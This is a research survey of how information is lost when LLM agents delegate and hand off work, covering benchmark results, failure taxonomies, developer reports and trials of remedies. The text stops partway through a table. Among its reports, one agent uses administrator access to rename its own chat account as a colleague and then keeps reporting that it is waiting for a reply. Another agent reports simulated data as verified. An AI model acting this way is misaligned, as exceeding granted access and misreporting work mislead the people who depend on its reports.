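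## Delegation and handoff experiments: what is lost between the agent that assigns work and the agent that does it

Coding agents that share a codebase can write to each other while they work, but delegation usually allows less communication. An orchestrator writes one instruction, and a subagent works alone in its own context and sends back one reply. In a handoff, an agent stops partway through a task and another continues from whatever notes the first one left. Either way, the receiver gets almost everything it will know about the sender's side of the work from a single piece of text.

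The receiver may lack information it needs because the sender never had it, left it out, or included it in a form the receiver didn't understand. These causes call for different remedies. For instance, asking the sender for a fuller message can't help if it never had the information. On real tasks, researchers can seldom tell the causes apart because they can't check what the sender knew, so several of the experiments below control what the sender knows.

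### What each subagent needs to know

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts all the necessary information in the sender's prompt, so a gap in the sender's instructions can't come from ignorance. Each of 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six subagents and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The sender must give each subagent the pieces it needs and nothing else. In one scenario, a theorist and a coder work on a mathematical problem, each with a reviewer, and the rules for reviewing the theory should go to the theorist's reviewer but not to the theorist. Every scenario also includes a tip about writing prompts, which might help the sender but is no use to any subagent.

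Each model did the task in two ways, by listing the pieces for each subagent and by writing the actual instructions. It passed only if every piece was in the right place. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 42.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13.9% of the time.

These pass rates understate how well the models delegate. When Opus 4.8 listed pieces, it included 95% of those that subagents needed, and it correctly placed 94% of the pieces it handed out. Yet it passed only 18% of the scenarios in that format. A model that places each of 20 pieces correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

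Models gave subagents some pieces of information they didn't need and left out others they did. In the written instructions, omissions outnumbered unneeded pieces for most models. When listing, the models averaged 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario (a leakage rate of 217.9% in the paper), while GPT-5.5 averaged about one every two scenarios. The most telling omissions were of background that several subagents needed. The 27 models in this analysis left it out for 12% to 39% of the subagents that produced work and 17% to 45% of those that reviewed it, depending on the type of team.

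A leak can do harm, as when a coder receives the reviewer's private tests and writes code just to pass them. But extra background is often harmless and sometimes useful. In the coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents did much better when each knew the other's request, which a strict rule of sharing only what is needed might have withheld. Sun and colleagues never ran the subagents, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of these errors would have spoiled the work.

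Some models seemed able to identify what a subagent needed but left it out of their instructions. When listing what the subagent needed, Claude Sonnet 5 included 94% of the necessary pieces, but its written instructions included only 58%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring program, which looks for distinctive phrases and can miss a good paraphrase. Some models also wrote instructions that could never have worked, such as an instruction to read a file placed inside that same file, where a subagent would see it only after opening the file.

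### Searching the web through a subagent

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, followed delegated tasks through to the final answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 30B for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Some facts predated the models' training cutoff (the point where their training text ends) and others came after it. A single agent could search the web. An orchestrator had no web search but could send each item to a copy of itself that had it. The copy started with an empty context and returned only its final answer.

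| Average accuracy | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Forced delegation did not change average accuracy on older facts but lowered it by nine points on newer ones. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 89% when it worked alone to 35% with forced delegation, and its accuracy on recent books fell from 91% to 60%. Those two results account for more than half of the average drop. Qwen3 did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons.

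Orchestrators often added wrong details to their instructions. The requests about books listed titles and asked for release years without identifying them as books. When GPT-5 told a subagent what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older titles and 6% for recent ones. It asked for the year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The novel turned up three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator answered with that year. For another 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked about a song of the same name and received the song's correct year, 2015.

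In these cases the orchestrator guessed what the title referred to and didn't tell the subagent it was guessing. The subagent couldn't see that the user had never mentioned a film or a song. A single GPT-5 agent also added wrong guesses to its searches for recent titles, but it was right more often (63%) and still had the original request in its context when the results came back.

Subagents sometimes left important information out of their reports. One orchestrator told a subagent to get growth rates from the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator sent out more requests that were also blocked. After a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for agents that were forced to delegate.

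The limits on searching may explain part of that gap. A subagent could make only two searches and open only three pages, while a single agent could save searches on easy items and use them on hard ones. When delegation was forced, telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 35% to 44% but lowered gpt-oss's from 73% to 64%.

An orchestrator can also understand a reply but not believe it. A gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator thought the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators questioned or rejected at most 0.3% of correct answers, but they sent the same task out again after 6% to 9% of them. Repeating the task is a reasonable way to check an answer that arrives without its evidence, but it duplicates work.

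### Replies in the agent's private vocabulary

A reply can contain the right result and still be useless to the reader. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight models carry out research and business projects for a scripted requester who saw only their replies. A reader model, taking the requester's place, listed the questions it would need answered to understand each reply and looked for the answers in everything the requester had seen. A reply failed if any of these questions remained unanswered, if it didn't answer the request, or if it was in the wrong language.

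Of 480 replies, 54% failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Replies that had the most work to report, those following three or more rounds of tool use, failed 70% of the time.

Of the failed replies, 46% referred to something the requester had never seen, and 42% used a label the agent had invented. In one reply, Opus 5 compared a result with a finding from "R07", the number a literature search had given to a paper. About half of the invented labels first appeared in the agent's own files, stored notes or tool commands.

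These labels are as short as "the ice skater" in the tangram game, but the requester had not helped make them and had never seen "R07", so it was not common ground. Shared training wouldn't have helped another copy of Opus 5 understand the label either, because it came from that one project.

Reminding the agents that the user had seen only the messages and earlier replies did not significantly change the failure rate, which in this test was 52% without the reminder and 50% with it. Giving them a list of requirements, which included answering the latest message first and defining every name the user hadn't seen, lowered the rate to 43%. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the replies to meet the same requirements, with access to the record of the work, the rate fell to 36%. The agents could therefore write more clearly for an outsider, but the reminder alone was not enough to make them do so.

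The standard is strict because a single unexplained expression fails a reply, but the reader model still agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 replies. However, the model stood in for a person rather than an orchestrator, which could quickly look up "R07" if it had access to the subagent's files. Without that access, an orchestrator would be in the requester's position and might repeat the label to the user.

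### Passing on what takes several attempts to learn

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested handoffs with 56 small text games whose rules players had to discover. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made another move first. If the player doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. Each attempt earns zero to five marks.

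The weakest model in the study finished 0.6% of its attempts with no advance information and 95.8% when given the rules in at most 300 characters. A short note can therefore hold the necessary knowledge, and even this model can use it.

Liu compared a single agent, which made eight attempts and kept its whole history, with a chain of eight agents, each of which made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. The layout changed every time, so only the rules were useful to pass on. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information. In the last four attempts, it averaged 4.41 when it kept its history and 3.77 in the chain. Experience raised its score by 2.45 marks, and the chain lost 0.64 of that gain, or 26%. This share ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in a chain did about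 as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

To find out where the loss arose, Liu ran two more kinds of chain on the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were:

| Arrangement | What the next player received | Average marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Chain with informed writers | A note of the same length, written from the record of every attempt | 3.47 |
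| Chain without notes | The record of every attempt | 4.29 |
| One agent | Its own history | 4.24 |

The total loss splits into three parts, one for each step up the table from the bottom row:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the player did not lower the score. Limiting the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by another 1.82. Showing the writer the full record therefore recovered 70% of the loss. The figure was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model. These percentages may be too high, because Liu picked worlds where the ordinary chain had done badly, and some of those chains were probably unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61%.

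Liu's explanation is that the writers hadn't yet worked out the rules. If a rule takes several attempts to discover, a writer with one attempt can't tell which observations matter, so it leaves out ones the next agent could have combined with its own. The contents of the notes fit this account. When a note contained a correct rule, the next note kept it almost 90% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note added it only about 15% of the time. In worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve alone within two attempts, the chain lost almost nothing.

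Asking writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, made little difference. Longer notes helped a great deal. With 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain scored 3.83 on the ten worst worlds, higher than the model scored with short notes written from the record. Longer notes have room for observations that nobody can explain yet, so they are a good alternative for developers who can't keep the whole record.

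Liu graded the notes but didn't test their writers, so some writers may have known a rule and left it out. Misunderstanding seems to have played little part, partly because Liu kept only worlds in which a model could succeed when given a full statement of the rules. Liu had to reword several of those statements before the model could act on them, even though they already contained every rule.

People may do better at this. Liu adapted the design from a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains learned roughly as fast as individuals who kept playing. But in Liu's version the layouts changed, so agents couldn't pass on a route, and many of the worlds took more than one attempt to understand.

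A single agent can have the same problem when it summarises its own context to make room, a process developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one of an agent's three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In a test from *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that repeatedly summarised a long document recalled about half of 12 facts, while one that could look up what it had dropped recalled about 95%.

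However, keeping the record may not be enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also found that saving the full context to a file didn't consistently beat ordinary summaries. An agent has to detect a possible gap before it opens the file, whereas Liu gave the record directly to the writer.

### Taking over unfinished code

Omissions in a handoff matter less for code because the files preserve much of the earlier work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 repair tasks and had a successor finish the job. Every successor got the original task and the current code. Some also got a full trace of the previous agent's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as test results and remaining doubts.

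| Tasks solved / median number of logged actions and results | Code only | Full trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 46.4% / 99 | 52.5% / 41 | 51.4% / 53 | 50.8% / 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% / 49 | 49.2% / 21 | 44.2% / 33 | 43.6% / 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3% / 175 | 49.2% / 73 | 43.6% / 123 | 44.8% / 125 |

Traces and notes shortened the work by 20% to 59% but had a smaller and less consistent effect on success. Successors without traces or notes could often recover the missing information by reading the code and running the tests again. Liu's chains, by contrast, had no files that preserved what earlier players had seen.

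The summary helped Devstral mainly by keeping it from breaking code that already worked. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with a summary than with only the code, and 13 of those came from handoffs where the code was already correct. With only the code, it broke almost a quarter of the correct solutions it inherited.

In one task, the successors with the trace or the summary succeeded, but the successor with the structured note failed. The note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The previous agent had this information, since it was in the trace, so it was lost when the note was written. In another task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. That note named the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix.

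A full trace can also mislead the model that receives it. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through coding tasks. The model that took over always got the edited files, along with either the full trace or no account of the earlier work. In the table, 0% means the pair did only as well as the weaker model alone, and 100% means it matched the stronger one.

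| Share of the stronger model's advantage kept | Full trace | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (weaker to stronger) | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (weaker to stronger) | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (stronger to weaker) | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (stronger to weaker) | 79% | 53% |

In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, weaker models benefited from a stronger model's trace, but stronger models did better without a weaker model's trace. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that agents do well with a complete record. However, Liu's record contained only screens and actions, while Ganz and colleagues' traces also included the previous model's reasoning, and they did not tell the successor that the model had changed. The stronger model may have treated the weaker one's mistakes as its own conclusions. KC and Budathoki labelled their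 traces as another agent's work and told successors to check them, and all three successors solved more tasks with the trace. Neither experiment tested the effect of the label alone.

### Receivers that cannot ask

In most of these experiments, the receiver couldn't ask the sender anything. Liu's players had only the note, and KC and Budathoki's successors had only the files and whatever came with them. The orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* could send a second instruction, but it went to a subagent with an empty context. Other designs have the same restriction. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a delegation benchmark, the receiving model sees only the written subtask and returns one response. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system that writes computer-checked proofs. Its subagents rely entirely on the instructions, notes and files that the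 orchestrator selects.

In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the sender presents an utterance but gets no evidence of understanding before the work begins. The experiments therefore measure how well agents write messages that must stand alone, not how well two agents could establish common ground if they could talk. They also can't show how often a receiver noticed a problem, because a subagent could have returned a year whether or not it doubted that *The Calamity Club* was a film.

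How much a question helps depends on why the information is missing. If the sender knew it, or used an unfamiliar label for it, one question might be enough. Liu's writers couldn't have supplied a rule they hadn't worked out, though a question might have prompted them to mention an observation they had thought unimportant. A question can also reveal that the sender guessed. The subagent that kept finding a novel called *The Calamity Club* could have asked why the orchestrator wanted a film, and the orchestrator would have found no mention of one in the user's request.

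Some systems allow follow-up. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal assistants in which agents can request clarification, and other researchers have tried a module that asks questions at handoffs. *MS-Eval* (2026), another delegation benchmark, requires orchestrators to give self-contained instructions but also recommends resuming a subagent that already has the relevant context. A resumed subagent still has its search results and error messages, so an orchestrator could ask how it reached an answer and learn that a website had blocked it.

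## What records of working multi-agent systems show

In the handoff experiments, researchers decided what each agent knew. Records of complete systems come from less controlled conditions but show a wider range of problems. The usual record is a trace, a log of what every agent in a run wrote, did and received. Most published traces come from open-source systems that researchers ran on benchmark tasks. For commercial products, the public evidence is mainly what their developers have chosen to describe.

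### Fourteen types of failure

The best-known study of such traces is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven frameworks. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The others are HyperAgent, which repairs code; AG2, a toolkit for building agent teams; and two general-purpose systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Six of the systems were run on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and each had a failure rate between 41% and 87%, though the benchmarks differed.

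Annotators built the list of failures from scratch by reading more than 150 traces from five of the frameworks, describing each problem they saw, and grouping similar descriptions until new traces added no new kinds of problem. Three annotators then applied the draft list separately to five traces and agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions over three rounds, and kappa rose to 0.88. OpenAI's o1, used as a judge, reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

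The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's specification, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. The high kappa shows that people who had worked out the definitions together could apply them consistently, but it was calculated from only 15 traces.

Cemri and colleagues describe an AppWorld run in which two agents failed for lack of one fact:

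1. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent read the documentation, which showed that the username had to be a phone number.
3. The phone agent didn't pass this on, and the login failed.
4. The supervisor didn't ask what the service required, and further attempts also failed.
5. The agents never completed the task.

One message in either direction would probably have been enough. An annotator could label this run as withheld information, a failure to ask for clarification, or both, so one breakdown in grounding can fall under several of MAST's types.

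### How the shares compare

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to apply the same labels to 95 failed runs. They haven't measured Claude's agreement with human annotators. The runs came from older public collections, mostly of Magentic-One and AG2 teams.

| Share of all labels | Cemri, April 2025 edition | Cemri, October 2025 edition | Wang, 2026 |
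|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% | About 4% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% | Under 2% |
| Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.9% | Under 2% |
| Ending too early | 7.8% | 6.2% | About 8% |

These are shares of labels, not runs, and a run can have several labels. The last column converts counts of runs to shares of labels using the average of 2.9 labels per run. For example, Wang and colleagues found a failure to ask in 12 of their 95 runs, which is 13% of the runs but about 4% of the labels.

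The share for failing to ask fell by about two-fifths between the first study's two editions, as its collection grew from about 200 traces to 1,642. The larger collection probably had a different mix of systems and tasks, so the drop doesn't show that agents got better at asking.

The low shares for ignored and withheld information are also weak evidence that these failures are rare. An annotator can easily see an agent repeat a step, the most common label in the April edition (17%), but has to work out what an agent knew and what its partner needed to see that it withheld something.

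Wang and colleagues looked more directly for overlooked information. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. Some of the evidence came from tools rather than other agents, so not all of it belongs under "ignoring another agent's input".

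How the researchers selected runs partly explains this result. They included only failed runs, and the main fault they recorded in each was the earliest one whose effects lasted until the end. If an agent had used the evidence to correct that fault, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Their finding that no response fully removed an error is therefore nearly true by definition. It is more informative that the evidence was available in 72% of the failures.

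Most of these failures started with one agent's error rather than a misunderstanding between agents. In 42% of the runs, the first fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it was something an agent made up. Coordination faults came first in only 8%. A partner that asked for evidence might still have caught many of the other faults.

### Other systems and other categories

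*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate list of failures, drawn from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. The debaters were open models, some of them small. The researchers found that the debaters failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and had a problem with consensus, such as agreeing too soon, in 83.4%. These figures can't be compared with the MAST shares because they count debates and use different categories. The 94.9% figure was also nearly guaranteed to be high, since a debate that had fully recovered would have ended with the right answer.

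*When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of agent teams writing code, reports a clearer case of failed grounding. In one task, eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation. All ten runs failed over whether to round after every step or once at the end. The teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. The choice affected the boundary between two agents' work, and no agent was responsible for making it. These teams might have earned credit on a measure that counts clarification requests, because they did raise the question.

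The MAST project has since moved away from a single list of failure categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that developers should derive the categories for each system from its own traces, because a general list can't reflect that system's tools and roles. On one benchmark, categories made this way matched experts' labels better than the benchmark's own categories did. If that holds generally, developers will get more useful diagnoses, but the share of failures in each category will be even harder to compare across systems.

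### What developers report

The fullest account of a commercial system is *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans a search and several subagents carry out parts of it at the same time. Early on, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

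The instruction didn't specify which shortage to research, and the subagents couldn't see which part of the subject the others had taken. Anthropic found that each subagent needed a goal, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Sending more messages didn't always help, because some early agents distracted each other with constant updates.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, advises developers against multi-agent systems. Yan gives the hypothetical example of two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both subagents the full request helps, but they may still choose clashing visual styles.

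Yan's explanation is that "actions carry implicit decisions". A subagent that draws a green pipe has also chosen a style, and its partner gets no sign that there was a choice to discuss. So Yan recommended having one agent do the work in sequence, with all its earlier decisions in its context.

Yan also gives a real example from 2024, when many coding products had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous and made the wrong edit. By 2025, developers more often had one model decide on the change and make it.

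The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic described searches, in which subagents mostly read. It also said most coding tasks were less suitable for multi-agent systems, because agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time".

Both companies have since revised their advice. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, usually with only one of them writing code. The company has also had a manager agent direct other copies of Devin, a newer arrangement that needed more work than it expected. Managers assumed that the other agents had the same information they did, and gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well. The other agents didn't pass on messages for the rest of the team unless developers specifically worked on getting them to do so.

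Cognition had a similar problem when a weaker model consulted a stronger one. When a question depended on a file the weaker model hadn't opened, the stronger model often made up theories about the file instead of telling the weaker model to read it. Yan describes the open problems as "all communication problems". Shared context isn't always an advantage, though. Cognition's code reviewer worked best when it was given no information about the first agent's work, partly because it then questioned choices the first agent had taken for granted.

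Anthropic is more cautious in a later article, *Building multi-agent systems*, than it was in 2025. It says some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. In one of its experiments, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed software, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses some of the message.

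These accounts come from companies with products to sell. Anthropic earns money when customers use more tokens, and Cognition sells the kind of agent that Yan recommends. Neither company says how many runs failed. Anthropic says it diagnosed failures by watching agents work step by step in simulations and tracing runs of the live product, but it doesn't say how common each cause was. Still, both companies have less reason to invent faults in their products than to exaggerate performance. They also agree about vague instructions and lost context, which lends some further support, although the accounts aren't fully independent because Cognition also uses Claude models.

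### Consequences for the person who delegated the work

A person who delegates a task may see only their request and the result. If an agent misreads the request early, other agents can do a lot of work based on that misreading. In the runs that Wang and colleagues could measure, the first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 10 of 59 runs by one kind of AG2 team, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. An agent that checks such work against the manager's instruction can approve it even though it answers the wrong question.

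The person may also be unable to correct the misreading in time. In Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in 2025, the lead agent couldn't redirect subagents once they had started and had to wait for all of them to finish.

A confident report can then hide the problem. Of the 95 failed runs, 72 ended with a wrong result and 23 with no answer. In one failed run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Anthropic says the main weakness of agents that check others' work is that they declare success after one or two tests.

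Wang and colleagues also reconstruct a run from TheAgentCompany, the simulated firm used in the tests of unclear instructions. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex. It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

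Anyone who read those reports would have thought Alex was slow to answer. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's name. An administrator could have changed it back, but only after noticing the problem. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, can't be reversed.

This happened in a simulation, and none of the 95 runs in the main analysis changed an outside system, so the traces give little direct evidence about how often misunderstandings cause lasting damage. The earlier tests with flawed instructions, in which some models cancelled a flight before questioning the request, are more informative about this.

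Starting again may not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it. They based these judgments on reading the traces and didn't rerun the agents.

### What the traces leave out

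Collections of failed runs can't show how often agents repair a misunderstanding and go on to succeed. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful debates for comparison and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Agents agreed too soon in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, so agreeing too soon doesn't always ruin the result.

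Agents also repair errors in runs that fail for other reasons. In most of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, human annotators had already marked one mistake as decisive. In 11 runs, the marked mistake came before the fault that Wang and colleagues identified. In most of these, the agents had fixed the marked mistake, and a different, uncorrected mistake led to the failure.

People also repair misunderstandings with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, points out that most research on agents' failures leaves out the corrections developers make while an agent is working. A benchmark trace has no developer to make these corrections, so a misunderstanding that a person would have fixed in one sentence may count as a complete failure.

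Some misunderstandings also leave nothing unusual in the trace. In an invented example from *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), an agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" to an agent in another time zone, which replies "Confirmed". An annotator would see a clear request and an acknowledgement, and the failure would become visible only when somebody missed the meeting.

Most trace collections also have no results from a single agent doing the same work, so nobody can tell which failures came from dividing it. Mediratta and colleagues made this comparison in their coding experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. When one agent had both requests, 92% of its failures involved code that didn't meet the tests' requirements, for instance because the logic was in the wrong place. When two agents had to make conflicting edits, in 58% of the failures each agent's part passed its own tests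 but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. When the agents wrote separate parts, in 53% of the failures the parts merged cleanly but were inconsistent about something like a function's name or the form of the data.

A direct comparison can mislead if one side uses more computation. Anthropic reported that its research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate browsing benchmark, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from more searching, whether or not the agents communicated well.

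Finally, a label doesn't show what caused the failure. Wang and colleagues found "incorrect verification" in 44 runs, but the first fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invention in another 16 and a garbled handoff in six. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. The same caution applies to the main causes that Khatua and colleagues assigned to failed coding runs.

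Assigning blame to one agent is especially awkward when the problem is a misunderstanding. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the source of failures, defines the responsible agent as the one acting at the step where the failure arose. Under this definition, only one of the two agents in the failed phone login could be responsible, although either could have prevented the failure.

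Sometimes the cause of a failure is outside the agents. While reading the Magentic-One traces, Wang and colleagues found that 25 of 58 runs had stopped because a content filter at the company supplying the model blocked a request from the orchestrator. The surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one browsing the web. That agent may well have made a mistake, but the trace can't show whether the team would have corrected it if the run had continued.

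## Trials of remedies: asking, checking, training and fixed formats

Failed runs suggest many remedies, but only a trial can show whether one works. Some remedies only change what agents read, by adding instructions (as in PARLEY), a strong model's opening message in a maze, or a note written from the full record. Others add a module that asks questions, reward a model in training for useful questions, bring in a third party that interrupts, or require a fixed message format so that less can go wrong.

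### Asking at the point of transfer

AgentAsk is a small model that reads each message between two agents and can ask a question before the work goes on. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed it after labelling errors in 824 logs of multi-agent runs, which they sorted into four types:

- Signal corruption (36.8%): the message passes on a wrong fact, value or structure.
- Data gap (29.1%): the message leaves out something the receiver needs, such as a unit or a condition.
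- Referential drift (27.3%): the agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing.
- Capability gap (6.8%): the work goes to an agent whose role doesn't suit it.

A receiver can understand a message that contains a wrong number, so a module that catches signal corruption does more to check the work than to establish that the message was understood.

For each message, AgentAsk receives the task, the sender, the receiver and their recent exchange. It decides whether to ask a question, then whether to ask the sender or the receiver, and then writes a short question. It was first trained to imitate a larger model's decisions on logged handoffs, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for a question that left nothing more to clarify at that handoff, −1 for one that didn't, and 0 for not asking. It also included a penalty for asking often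 and a bonus when the whole task succeeded.

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. In one of the systems, MasRouter, they also compared other models in the role of clarifier:

| Clarifier added to MasRouter | Average gain (points) | Extra time | Extra cost |
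|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B, both training stages | 3.3 | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 | 19% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, both training stages | 0.6 | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation only | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

GPT-5, not AgentAsk, achieved the gain of "up to 4.69%" reported in the paper's summary. The extra time reached 19% in another of the systems, although the summary puts it below 10%.

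The table shows that the gain depends heavily on which model asks. The same training did little for Llama, and GPT-4o-mini gained only about a point from being questioned by another copy of itself. A clarifier that can solve the task may help by hinting at a mistake, whether or not the agents had misunderstood each other. One question settled 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of signal corruption problems, but only 58.3% of referential drift problems, the type closest to a failure of grounding, which is consistent with this explanation. AgentAsk itself decided when a problem was settled, so these rates may be too high.

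The paper's comparison of training algorithms also looks unreliable, because all 20 scores for one alternative algorithm are identical to those of the systems with no clarifier.

### Rewarding a question by its answer

Because a well-phrased question is useless if the reply doesn't help, two training methods from 2026 reward a question by how much its answer raises the probability a model assigns to the right result.

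Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call their method CIGAsk. It uses a fixed reference model, which doesn't change during training. Let *y* be the right answer, *h* the conversation up to and including the question, and *u* the user's reply. The information gain of the question is

IG = log P(*y* | *h*, *u*) − log P(*y* | *h*)

where P is the probability that the reference model gives. The reward is 0.3 times this gain, with very large and very small gains capped. A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. For an ambiguous request, it is +0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking. For a clear request, it is −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

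In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019. Suppose that the reference model gives the right figure a probability of 0.4 before any reply. If "Which period are you asking about?" raises this to 0.8, the gain is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. If the model asks only for "more context" and the user repeats the request, the gain is about zero. Before the training program rescales the rewards, they would be:

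| What the model does | Final answer | Information gain | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the period and answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 1.51 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Asks for more context and answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew what each question meant. The answer score measures overlap with the right answer, and a perfect score is 1.

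| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
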